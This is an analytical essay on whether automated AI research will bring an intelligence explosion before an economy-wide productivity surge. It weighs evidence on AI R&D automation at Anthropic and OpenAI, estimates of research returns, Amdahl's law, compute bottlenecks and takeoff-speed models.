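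Modis argues well that exponentials end, but his argument about when they end is weaker. An S-curve is almost identical to an exponential in its early stages, so one cannot tell from early data how high the ceiling is. His factor of 7 to 14 comes from a few cases where he judged by eye when the effect on society became serious. His forecasts had mixed results at best. He expected internet use outside the United States and the European Union to level off at about a third of the population within ten years, but it has since risen well past that.

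Kurzweil accepted that each technology follows an S-curve but expected new technologies to take over as old ones levelled off. Modis replied that a series of S-curves is part of a larger S-curve, which also levels off. Even if he is right, the larger curve could level off far above anything that exists today.

### When a measure becomes infinite harmlessly

Whether growth becomes infinite can also depend on what A measures. Suppose A is the average number of hours an AI works before it makes a mistake. If it fails in 1% of hours, A is 100. If it fails in 0.1%, A is 1,000, and if it never fails at a certain kind of task, A is infinite. An infinite A is possible here because it corresponds to a small change in the AI's success rate, from 99.9% to 100%.

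Ord uses black holes to distinguish infinities that depend on how something is measured from those that don't. Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 description of a black hole gave infinite values at the event horizon and at the centre. Physicists took decades to establish that the infinity at the horizon came from the choice of coordinates, while the one at the centre remains under any choice. An infinite average time between mistakes is like the infinity at the horizon, because it disappears when one measures the success rate instead.

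He applies this to a widely used measure of AI progress, the time horizon published by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. The time horizon is the length of task that an AI completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs for it. METR's current tasks cannot measure horizons beyond 16 hours. Even with unlimited tasks, an infinite horizon would mean only that the AI could do work of that kind for any length of time. The AI might still learn slowly from new examples or lack creativity. An infinite horizon also might not shorten the generation time, because the horizon measures how long a task an AI can handle, not how fast it works.

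Computing efficiency could be misleading in a similar way. Much recent progress comes from training AI on problems whose answers a computer can check. An AI with unlimited computing power might master all of these problems and still do poorly at work that nobody knows how to score automatically.

Other changes of measure do not affect whether growth reaches a singularity. Ratings of chess programs, for example, have risen roughly linearly. These ratings are logarithms of the odds of winning, so the odds have risen roughly exponentially. But a number becomes infinite exactly when its logarithm does, so neither measure could reach a singularity without the other.

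### How fast finite growth can be

Ord does not find this reassuring. Suppose AI improved by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after, with the rate rising by ten percentage points every month. This curve, roughly e^(0.05t²) with t in months, never reaches a singularity, although in many economists' models rising growth rates would be a sign of one. It still rises more than a thousandfold in the first year and about a millionfold in 16.7 months, far more than the 600-fold rise on the curve that would have become infinite without its one-month minimum.

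Growth can be dangerous without accelerating. If AI made research ten times as fast and the speed then stayed constant, progress would follow the same curve as before, but a decade of it would arrive every year. Safety researchers, companies and governments would have about five weeks to deal with changes that would otherwise have taken a year, unless AI sped up their work as well.

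## Whether AI research is automated before the rest of the economy

An intelligence explosion, even one that stays finite, could come before or after a productivity surge, depending largely on which work AI can do first. If AI can do much of the work in offices, shops and factories before it can do much AI research, output per hour rises first, as Christiano expects. If it can do AI research first, AI progress could speed up enormously while the economic statistics look normal.

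If AI research were automated first, productivity statistics would initially look normal because so few people do that research. More than 150 million people work in the United States alone, so if AI did all the work of ten thousand researchers, it would directly replace less than 0.01% of the country's workforce. Any visible effect on output would come later, from what the improved AI did in the rest of the economy.

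The order may also differ for partial and complete automation. AI could speed up research substantially while people still did the hardest parts, and those parts might take longer to automate than most ordinary jobs.

### Why ordinary work might come first

The fullest argument for this order is *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, a 2025 essay from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. It responds to the heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, who had all described scientific research as a main way AI would benefit the world.

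Epoch AI first argues that research contributes little to growth today. Between 1988 and 2022, American labour productivity grew by about 1.9% a year. Research funded by private firms contributed about 0.2 percentage points of this, and public research about the same, so all research accounted for roughly a fifth. About half of the growth came from giving workers more capital, and much of the rest from better management, learning on the job and the spread of existing knowledge.

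The essay then compares what more labour and more research would add to output. A 10% increase in labour raises output by about 6%. A 10% increase in research spending probably raises it by about a fifth as much, or 1.2%. Even if research caused all growth in total factor productivity, the increase would be about 3%. Employers also spend about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour. Epoch AI concludes that AI will earn most of its money, and add most to growth, by doing ordinary jobs.

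These figures compare equal percentage increases, which require very different numbers of AI workers. If the economy spends twenty times as much on labour as on research labour, a 10% increase in labour takes about twenty times as many AI workers as a 10% increase in research labour. On Epoch AI's numbers, the first AI workers might therefore add more to output in research than in ordinary jobs, if they had the equipment they needed. The argument for ordinary jobs is stronger when there are many AI workers, because research could not absorb them all.

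The essay's reply is that most of the benefit of research goes to people other than the firm that pays for it, so firms have little reason to use AI for research. But AI companies are unusual, because a developer that improves its own models keeps much of the gain, at least until its rivals catch up. It can reasonably automate its own research early even if ordinary work is worth far more to the economy as a whole.

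Epoch AI's other argument is that researchers do much more than reason. The essay lists 14 tasks that O*NET, a database of American occupations, gives for medical scientists. It judges that abstract reasoning alone is enough for only six of them, and for only one of the five most important. The others include handling toxic materials, preparing tissue samples and directing studies. An AI that could do all this could also do most other jobs, so Epoch AI expects companies to automate a large share of the general workforce before AI fully takes over research.

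The example suits medicine better than AI, because AI researchers do not prepare tissue samples and do almost all of their work on a computer. Epoch AI has since pointed out that O*NET is too coarse to describe their work, and has proposed a detailed list of tasks for AI research alone. Part of the argument still applies, because AI researchers also manage long projects, coordinate with colleagues and decide what is worth trying. Those skills are useful in many office jobs, so an AI that had them would probably be used outside AI labs too.

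Epoch AI also predicts that waves of automation will displace workers on a large scale, and that public opinion about AI will shift profoundly, before AI causes explosive growth or rapid scientific progress.

### Why AI research might come first

AI research is unusually easy to automate. The work is digital, running code shows whether it fails, and many experiments produce a score, so developers can train AI on the work and check the results with little effort. The companies that do the research also own the models, so they can use each new model immediately, as in Yudkowsky's scenario.

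For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and other organisations in August and September 2025. Seventeen described much the same path, in which AI first speeds up programming, then handles parts of a research project under human direction, and finally runs whole projects by itself. One researcher at a leading AI company thought a model that was really good at coding would already be most of the way to doing AI research.

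Fifteen of the 25 distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected ideas to be harder to automate. Two of them thought AI could easily produce ideas but would struggle to tell the good ones from the bad. If they are right, AI could take over most of the hours of work in AI research long before the research could proceed without human researchers.

The interviews also covered what a company would do with an AI that could do AI research. Of the 20 people who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep such models for internal use, and a fifth expected them to release them publicly. The rest thought it would depend on the company or on government, or that companies would sell weaker versions and keep the best for themselves. (The paper's abstract gives a higher count, with 17 of the 25 expecting companies or governments to reserve such systems increasingly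 for themselves.)

This choice affects the order even if AI is equally good at research and ordinary work. A company with a limited number of chips must divide them between its own researchers and its customers. One participant suggested that $100,000 of computing could replace $1 million of researchers' salaries. At that rate, few customers could outbid the company's own laboratory. Twelve participants also said that selling a model could help competitors catch up.

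Ten participants mentioned pressure in the other direction. Developers need revenue to satisfy investors, and a start-up founder said that the laboratories have to raise another $20 billion every year. A researcher at a leading company added that AI developers know little about other industries and would gain more by trading with them than by trying to automate everything themselves.

Selling weaker versions of its AI would satisfy investors and still leave the developer ahead. Other firms would become more productive, but they would be using older AI than the developer was using for research.

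These interviews are better evidence of what researchers argue than of how many hold each view. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, of whom 25 agreed, and they found some of those 25 by searching for papers on self-improving AI. Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. The company researchers have seen more of the progress firsthand, but people who believe in rapid progress are also more likely to take those jobs.

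### What AI does inside the laboratories

Anthropic publishes the most detailed figures. Its R&D Automation Index uses a scale that Epoch AI devised, which runs from AL0, where AI has no part in a task, to AL5, where AI does the whole task alone. At AL3, AI "collaborates", doing large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

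According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic's AI, Claude, led under 1% of the company's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August. By August, Claude was at least collaborating on more than 90% of the work, but none of the work had reached AL5.

According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic built the index from about 15,000 tasks drawn from its July 2026 work records, including Slack messages, and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude then analyzed how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the grades.

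Claude was therefore grading its own contribution. A generous grader would probably exaggerate the figures for both months, so this bias casts more doubt on the 26% than on the steep rise. The grades also measure who does the work rather than how quickly it gets done. If a person has to check everything carefully, a task that Claude leads may take almost as long as before.

A study of Anthropic's workforce supports this caution. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that AI agents (systems that carry out tasks over many steps) worked more hours than Anthropic's employees for the first time in March 2026. By August, the agents that employees directed were working six times as many hours as the employees themselves. But agents spent about 80% of their session time waiting for a person to respond. If the reported hours include this waiting, agents did only about 1.2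 hours of work for each hour an employee worked.

OpenAI announced on 6 September 2026, in *Research acceleration*, that by its own measurements it had built an "automated research intern". OpenAI used the term for a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct the work and set the priorities. Help Net Security reported that a person had to intervene in more than half of the agents' successful tasks of four to eight hours. The word "intern" seems fair, since an intern who needs help can still save a supervisor time, but the system is well short of one that could run OpenAI's research.

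Kirgis and colleagues tested more of the job in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had written the papers rejected both results. The outcome was similar when Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the cases with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

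Two papers are a very small sample, and both companies have since released stronger models. Still, the result matches the distinction Field and colleagues' participants drew, since the agents could carry out the work but could not yet turn it into research that experts would accept.

None of this shows whether AI progress has become faster. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best outside evidence. METR's researchers spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

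METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training did not explain the acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's tentative estimate that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of it. On the simplest reading, AI assistance alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times its former rate.

The estimate could be quite inaccurate. Lorica notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and that it falls to 1.4 if one includes models from other laboratories. The benchmarks favour tasks with clear answers, on which AI may have improved faster than on messier work. Before publication, Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't properly check the reasoning.

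Employees gave much higher figures in informal polls, estimating that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR considered these polls very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and one person's gain does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

If the true figure is close to 1.9, AI was already speeding up AI research substantially while people remained in charge of it, since staff told METR they used AI mainly as an assistant. That would weaken Epoch AI's argument that research has strong bottlenecks because scientists had automated a good deal of programming without any dramatic acceleration in science. In AI research, at least at one company, a noticeable acceleration seems to have followed, though a doubling of pace is far from an intelligence explosion.

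METR's estimate includes several models that Anthropic had not released. The blogger thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could have seen a single jump followed by progress at the old rate. METR's separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models Anthropic had in mid-July had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold for automated research.

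### Adoption in the rest of the economy

Many more firms use AI than a few years ago, but most still do not. The share of American firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to Census Bureau figures that the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok both discussed in August 2026. Large firms are further along. In *The state of AI in 2026*, the consultancy McKinsey found that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up their use of agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share of firms that reported any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%.

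AI agents do a narrow range of work. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the actions that agents took through Anthropic's public interface, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Programming is a large part of AI research, but thousands of other firms also employ programmers. AI may therefore automate some AI research and some work elsewhere in the economy at the same time.

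Anthropic also interviewed 58 of its business customers and published the results on 23 November 2026. Head Topics' *AI導入事例の多くはコスト削減ではなく生産性の向上と加速によって価値を生み出しており* reports that these firms more often valued AI for letting them do more work or improve their service than for cutting costs. Employees lost their jobs to automation at only two of the firms, although about two-thirds said they had hired fewer people because of AI. A productivity surge might begin this way, with firms doing more work while hiring fewer people. But as Anthropic customers, these firms are probably ahead of most others in adopting AI, and even they showed little sign of the mass displacement that Epoch AI expects before research is fully automated.

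The main figures on adoption are these:

| Measure | Earlier | Latest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's AI research and development that Claude leads | under 1% (February 2026) | 26% (August 2026) |
| American firms that use AI | 18% | 22% (eight months later) |
| Firms with revenue above $1 billion that are scaling up agents | 27% (2025) | 40% (2026) |

The 26% and the 40% do not show that large firms are ahead of Anthropic. Anthropic's figure is a share of the work, and it counts a task only if AI does most of it. A large firm can count as scaling up agents even if they do a tiny part of its work, and a firm can count as using AI if it uses AI for anything at all.

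The figures suggest that automation has gone further at Anthropic than in the wider economy. If the 22% of firms that use AI employ half of all workers, AI would have to lead 52% of the work in those firms to lead 26% of the work in the economy, and nothing in the surveys suggests that it does. Some employees use AI without their employer's knowledge, but they are unlikely to make up the difference.

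This is evidence that AI research comes first, but only for partial automation. Epoch AI's claim concerns full automation, and Anthropic reported no full automation in any part of its research. Claude's share could rise quickly to 80% and then stall because the remaining work requires the judgement and planning that the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study seem to have lacked, which would give other industries time to catch up. Anthropic is also an extreme case even among technology companies. According to NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why*, the workforce study itself includes a warning that much of what Anthropic does cannot be replicated across the economy.

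A fairer comparison would use the same measure for AI research and the rest of the economy. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) argue that no single measure is enough and that existing benchmarks mostly test software engineering. They recommend tracking, among other measures, the number of human researchers a company employs and the share of its research spending that goes to capital instead of people. Economists already track the split between capital and labour in the wider economy. If labour's share fell sharply in AI research but held steady elsewhere, that would be good evidence that AI was replacing researchers first, although the share could also fall because AI companies were spending more on chips for other reasons.

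Headcount figures do not yet show AI replacing technical staff. Anthropic tripled in size in a year and was still hiring more technical staff, although the junior share of those hires had fallen from 27% to 9%. If AI still needs people to direct it, companies would be expected to hire more of them, because each person who can direct many agents becomes more valuable. This growth could continue until shortly before AI no longer needed people, so headcount would give little warning of full automation.

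## Whether bottlenecks stop the feedback loop

Even if AI took over all AI research while people still did most other work, AI progress might not keep accelerating. Improvements get harder to find once researchers have made the easy ones, and research needs computing power, data and time as well as researchers. An intelligence explosion can happen only if the AI workforce grows fast enough to overcome these obstacles.

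### Why the threshold is 1

The returns to research, r, are the number of times a technology's efficiency doubles when the total research effort behind it doubles. Doubling the effort makes software four times as efficient if r is 2, but only about 1.4 times as efficient if r is 0.5.

The table applies this to fully automated research, in which each doubling of efficiency also doubles the number of AI researchers. It assumes that twice as many researchers do twice as much research in a month.

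| r | Research needed for the next doubling, compared with the last | Researchers available | Time the next doubling takes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 4 times as much | 2 times as many | 2 times as long |
| 1 | 2 times as much | 2 times as many | the same |
| 1.39 | 1.65 times as much | 2 times as many | 82% as long |
| 2 | 1.41 times as much | 2 times as many | 71% as long |

At r = 1 the two effects cancel and software keeps doubling at a steady pace. When r is above 1, each doubling is faster than the last. For an r of 1.39, Chan and colleagues got 76% instead of 82% because their λ, the exponent on research labour, is above 1.

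Progress continues even if r is below 1. At r = 0.5, software improves by the same amount every month. If the first doubling took 4.5 months, software would be almost five times as efficient after 17 months, compared with about 14 times at r = 1.

The threshold also leaves out the jump in speed when AI researchers first replace human ones. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a 2025 report by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, separates this jump from any later acceleration. Progress becomes much faster as soon as the automated workforce is far larger than the human one, and r determines whether it then keeps accelerating. With r a little below 1, AI could still improve very quickly for a while before progress slows.

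### How researchers estimate r

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) estimated r for three fields of AI. They measured research effort by counting published papers, and output by how fast the computing power needed for a given result had fallen. The available estimates of output give only an average rate of progress, so they had to assume progress was steady.

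Chan and colleagues got their figure of 1.39 by averaging the results for the three fields. Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) lists other estimates, including one for computer chess and two from Forethought. Eth and Davidson's report gave a range of 1 to 4. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) used a central value of 1.2.

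| Field | Central estimate of r | Range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Language models (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Computer vision (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Reinforcement learning (Ho and Whitfill) | between 1.2 and 1.9 | 0.38–2.71 |
| Computer vision (Forethought) | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |

Most central estimates are above 1, but only the range for language models is entirely above 1. The central estimate for chess is below 1, and chess has the best record of output because the ratings of chess programs give a full history instead of an average.

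Counting papers misses ideas that one field borrows from another. For example, language models use residual connections, a design feature that came largely from work on computer vision. Ho and Whitfill therefore tried a second method based on OpenAI's own spending and staff from 2022 to 2025. Spending on computing grew about 3.7-fold a year, staff about 2.3-fold, and the efficiency of training about threefold. They gave computing two-thirds of the weight, roughly its share of OpenAI's research budget. On those figures, r is about 0.96.

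This method leaves out ideas that OpenAI took from outside. Research effort probably grew more slowly in universities than at OpenAI, so including universities would raise r. Chan and colleagues point to another error, which would make the estimate of r too high. Computing power grew rapidly throughout the period, and some of the progress credited to better software may have depended on it. For example, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains with a lot of computing power and fairly small ones without it. In an explosion driven by software alone, computing power would barely grow, so r could be lower than in the past.

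Most of the estimates also omit improvements made after a model's main training. They treat better AI as equivalent to more AI, although it may be impossible to replace one brilliant researcher with any number of mediocre ones. Accounting for either factor would probably raise r. I. J. Good's feedback loop is therefore plausible, but the estimates are too rough to show which side of the threshold AI research is on.

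### Amdahl's law

Even a high r would not help if some part of research stayed slow. In the 1960s, the computer architect Gene Amdahl pointed out that speeding up part of a job has a limited effect on the whole. If a job takes ten hours and AI does nine hours of it instantly, the job still takes an hour, so it goes only ten times as fast.

In general, if AI does a share p of the work s times as fast as people, the whole job goes

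1 / (1 − p + p/s)

times as fast.

| Share of the work AI does | Overall speed-up if AI is 10 times as fast | Overall speed-up if AI takes no time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 100 |
| 100% | 10 | no limit |

If Claude instantly completed the 26% of Anthropic's research and development that it led in August 2026, and nothing else changed, the work as a whole would go only about 1.35 times as fast.

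These limits don't rule out an intelligence explosion. Research that went ten times as fast would be one by most definitions, even if it never got any faster. The ceiling also rises as AI takes over more tasks, from 10 times the original speed at 90% of tasks to 100 times at 99%.

### Computing power for experiments

AI researchers need a lot of computing power to test their ideas. Ho and Whitfill consider a case where computing accounts for two-thirds of research effort and its supply is fixed, so extra researchers add to only the remaining third. Their estimates of r then fall by two-thirds, from 1.89 to 0.63 for language models and from 1.26 to 0.42 for computer vision, and none stays above 1.

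The size of the correction depends on how well researchers can make up for a lack of computing power, for instance by designing experiments more carefully. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of computing, companies use σ% more computing per researcher. If σ is 0, research needs researchers and computing in fixed proportions. If σ is below 1, adding researchers alone can speed up research only to a certain point, but there is no such limit if σ is 1 or above.

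In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson discussed a case where σ is about 0.83. An unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would then make software progress about 30 times as fast. If computing and labour start with equal weight, the maximum speed-up is 2^(σ/(1−σ)), which is 32 in this case, 2 if σ is 0.5, and about 1,000 if σ is 0.91.

The main evidence on σ at the time came from manufacturing plants, which may be a poor guide to AI research. A reader also objected that the ratio of researchers to computing power in AI had changed by orders of magnitude. If σ were low, one of the two should have become a severe bottleneck by then, and neither had. Davidson accepted this and concluded that σ was probably higher than 0.83 in this simple model, though he thought the objection was weaker if research depends on experiments nearly as large as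 the best current models.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their resources between research computing and staff, in data spanning 2014 to 2024. As computing got cheaper, the companies bought so much more of it per employee that σ came out at about 2.6. On that estimate, researchers can easily make up for a shortage of computing.

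Whitfill and Wu then counted how many experiments a company could run at close to the size of its best models. Those models had grown so quickly that each experiment became more expensive, yet companies did not switch to using more staff. This time they estimated σ at about zero, which would mean millions of extra researchers could achieve very little without more computing power.

They leaned towards the second estimate but did not put much weight on it. They had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always the same multiple of training computing, based on one ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. This assumption holds the number of full-size experiments constant over time, but that number is one of the two quantities whose relationship they were trying to measure.

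Forethought replies to the bottleneck argument that better software also reduces the compute each experiment needs. If software becomes twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments of a given kind. In an online discussion of their results, Whitfill and Wu agreed that this could allow an explosion even if σ were low. But it doesn't help if experiments have to be run at the scale of the best models, because more efficient software makes those models more powerful, and a full-size experiment still takes up as much of the company's hardware as before.

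A company could get around this by pausing work on more powerful models and making models of current ability cheaper. This would give it far more AI researchers of the same ability, which it could then use to design better models.

A central question is therefore how much small experiments can teach researchers about large models. Josephson's team at the University of Chicago's XLab found that the improvements that help large models most also take the most computing power to discover and confirm (Josephson, *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, 2025). Chan and colleagues reply that researchers can already predict some results from very small experiments, and that AI might learn to do this better. Ho and Whitfill propose a direct test that would randomly assign researchers different computing budgets and compare what they discover.

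### Two conditions for an explosion

Tadepalli separates two kinds of progress that a single r combines. Capability is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is how much research AI can do on those tasks with a given amount of computing power. Amdahl's table shows why both matter. If AI is always ten times as fast as people, automating more tasks can never make research more than ten times as fast. The same tenfold limit applies if AI gets faster but always does 90% of the work.

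In this model, with computing power and human staff fixed, an explosion happens only if two separate returns are both above 1:

efficiency returns = λη/β > 1

capability returns = λμ/((1 − σ)β) > 1

As before, λ measures how much extra research effort speeds up progress, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. When AI technology improves by 1%, efficiency rises by η% and the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks by μ%. The parameter σ measures how well one research task can substitute for another. The lower of the two returns determines whether progress accelerates in the long run.

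The second condition is a more flexible version of Amdahl's law. If AI can do 90% of the tasks and σ is zero, research can go at most ten times as fast, as Amdahl calculated. If σ is 0.61, Tadepalli's central value, it can go at most about 370 times as fast.

Tadepalli estimates efficiency returns by comparing annual growth in efficiency (about 2.5-fold) with annual growth in research staff (about 2.4-fold). This gives returns of 1.07, just above the threshold. For capability, Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon, which had doubled every 131 days since 2023, and attributes 46% of that growth to better software. Given an assumed split of research work between short and long tasks, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work still left to people. Capability returns are then 3.45, so AI seems to be learning new tasks quickly enough, and efficiency is the more likely limit.

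All these inputs are uncertain, so Tadepalli ran the model 200,000 times with values drawn from plausible ranges. Efficiency had the lower returns in 80% of the runs, and an explosion occurred in 49%. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as the probability of an explosion, because the ranges were chosen to cover the published evidence.

The result for efficiency depends heavily on the measurement used. One estimate, based on the price of running models, implies that efficiency grows 3.2-fold a year, which would give returns of about 1.4. Another comes from researchers who retrained older designs with and without particular innovations. They accounted for a nearly 7,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023, but all except a factor of about 2.6 came from changes whose benefit depends on the scale of training. At a fixed scale, efficiency therefore grew only 9% a year, which would give returns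 of about 0.1.

Hard tasks could still be the bottleneck. If research tasks cannot substitute for one another at all, and long tasks make up the largest share of the work in Tadepalli's range, capability returns fall to about 0.54. The distribution of task lengths comes from 96 tasks that METR uses to test AI, and research inside a laboratory may involve many more long projects.

The model includes the computing power that runs AI researchers but not the computing power for their experiments. If Whitfill and Wu's second estimate is right, an explosion might not happen even when both of Tadepalli's conditions hold. The model also assumes that people always keep some tasks, so it doesn't cover the fully automated research that Chan and colleagues consider.

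### Weak links in the economy

The same reasoning applies to total output, although an economy can grow in more ways than a laboratory with a fixed number of computers. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) cites an estimate of about 0.32 for the returns to research in the whole American economy. On its own, that is far too low for growth to keep accelerating. But if AI can replace workers, the economy can also invest its output in more machines and more AI workers. In the paper's model, growth accelerates if a 1% increase in the combined stock of machines and AI workers raises output by more than 0.68%.

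That condition is easy to meet, because by the argument about copying factories the figure should be close to 1%. Erdil and Besiroglu still give only about even odds to widespread automation followed by growth of 30% a year or more this century. They worry about regulation, inputs such as land and energy that are hard to increase quickly, and using economic models far outside the conditions in which economists have tested them.

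Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* (2026), calculate that AI automating 13% of tasks in every sector, including research, would be enough to cause explosive growth, and that automating 8% would double the long-run growth rate. Automating a task in computer hardware research would move the economy about ten times as far toward explosive growth as automating a task in ordinary production, because hardware research has had unusually high returns.

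The 13% figure is so low partly because, in the model, plentiful AI work can make up for scarce human work. The economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti argue that weak links would prevent this. As Davidson and colleagues explain, once AI work is abundant, more of it adds less and less, because the tasks that only people can do slow everything else down. Davidson and colleagues agree that such bottlenecks are important, but reply that AI could overcome them by taking over the remaining tasks quickly enough, which is the same race as in Tadepalli's second condition.

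Jones's weak-link argument is a good reason to doubt that growth would keep accelerating to a singularity, but a much weaker reason to doubt a productivity surge. If AI made 90% of the economy's work effortless and the other 10% stayed as slow as before, output could still rise tenfold. Spread over ten years, that would be growth of about 26% a year, faster than the world economy has ever grown.

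### What bottlenecks do to the order of events

People often give bottlenecks as a general reason to expect slow change. For the order of events, it matters which process they slow.

A shortage of computing power for experiments would slow AI research but leave existing AI just as useful to other businesses. Those businesses would have more time to adopt it before an intelligence explosion, so a productivity surge would be more likely to come first. Adoption would also speed up if AI companies responded to the shortage by making current models cheaper.

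Slow physical work and slow adoption would make an intelligence explosion more likely to come before a productivity surge, because they delay other firms much more than they delay a laboratory that is improving software.

A shortage of data would probably have the same effect. Chan and colleagues report that the supply of text on the internet will grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the present rate of progress. AI can make up for the shortage where its own attempts are quick to check, as in AI research, but in biology and many other fields it may have to wait for slow, expensive real-world results.

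A general shortage of chips could delay either the surge or the explosion, depending on how companies divided their chips between customers and research.

If better software alone could not sustain the loop, more and better chips still might. Making them would require new factories, machines and power stations. Output would probably rise noticeably during construction, so a productivity surge would be more likely to precede an explosion that depended on hardware than one that depended on software alone.

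### Whether the loop already sustains itself

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) examines how strong the feedback is now, while people still do part of the research. Better algorithms can lead directly to further improvements. They also produce more capable AI, which helps to find the next improvements, but this second effect can be weakened by a shortage of human labour or of computing power for experiments, training or running AI researchers.

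By their definition, acceleration is self-sustaining if AI would keep speeding up its own progress even without more human researchers or more computing power for training. Drawing on that analysis, Chan and colleagues judge that AI assistance has not yet reached that level but is probably approaching it.

This is a different test from whether AI progress has already sped up. A company might adopt AI tools, double its pace once and then stay at the new speed. METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace had risen 1.9-fold could reflect either a one-time increase or the start of a sustained acceleration. The estimate is also too uncertain to show whether the pace has doubled.

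Waiting for the growth rate to double could also take too long. On the curve that Li and colleagues calculated from Chan and colleagues' figures, the growth rate doubles after about eight months, halfway to the model's singularity.

Li and colleagues also calculated how many improvements an ideal observer would need to see to distinguish acceleration from steady growth. If each improvement makes software 5% better, and the observer accepts a 5% chance of error either way, their formula gives about 45. By then software would be about nine times as efficient, and nine or ten of the 17 months would have passed. This assumes the observer sees every improvement as it happens and knows the original rate exactly.

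Companies instead publish figures such as OpenAI's report that by mid-August 2026 its AI agents ran for 3.1 working days for every day a person worked. Li and colleagues point out that such figures measure neither effective research effort nor r. Chan and colleagues say that estimating r properly would require knowing how companies divide their research spending among staff, experiments and the computers that run AI researchers.

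## How long the interval between surge and explosion would be

If AI's feedback on its own development can sustain itself, the speed of that feedback determines whether the economy has time to surge before an intelligence explosion. *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, an article from the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, sorts forecasters into two camps. One expects steady progress and then an intelligence explosion of three to twelve months, driven by better software. The other expects AI, technology and industry to accelerate together over five to twenty years, driven by chips and robots. Output would surge for years in the slower case while AI was still improving, but in the faster case the explosion could be over before most firms had changed how they work.

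### Why a slow takeoff brings effects sooner

Christiano's slow takeoff brings large effects early, as a comparison of two imaginary worlds illustrates. In both, output is 100 in 2030 and 800 in 2040. In the gradual world, output doubles in six years, then in three, then in one. In the sudden world, output grows by 3% a year until 2039 and then rises sixfold.

| Year | Output in the gradual world | Output in the sudden world |
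| --- | --- | --- |
| 2030 | 100 | 100 |
| 2036 | 200 | 119 |
| 2039 | 400 | 130 |
| 2040 | 800 | 800 |

The gradual world is richer at every date in between because its economy grows by 12% a year from the start, while people in the sudden world see nothing unusual until 2039. Someone who expects a slow takeoff to end in 2040 should therefore expect much larger changes by 2036 than someone who expects a fast takeoff to end that year.

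A gradual takeoff can still be steep. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on takeoff speeds* compares it to skiing down Mount Everest, which is continuous but terrifying.

### Davidson's compute-centred model

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, put AI research and the world economy into one simulation. Its central quantity is effective compute, which is the computing power used in the largest training run, adjusted for the quality of the software:

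effective compute = software efficiency × computation per dollar × dollars spent

The simulation repeats these steps:

1. Investors spend more on training, while researchers improve chips and software. All of this raises effective compute.
2. More effective compute lets AI do a larger share of cognitive tasks.
3. AI that does ordinary work raises world output, so there is more money for training.
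4. AI that does research speeds up progress in chips and software.

Takeoff is again the period between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could automate all of them. "Readily" means that firms would profit from making the necessary changes and could make them within a year. World output is about $100 trillion a year and workers receive roughly half of it, so the starting point corresponds to AI that could add about $10 trillion a year.

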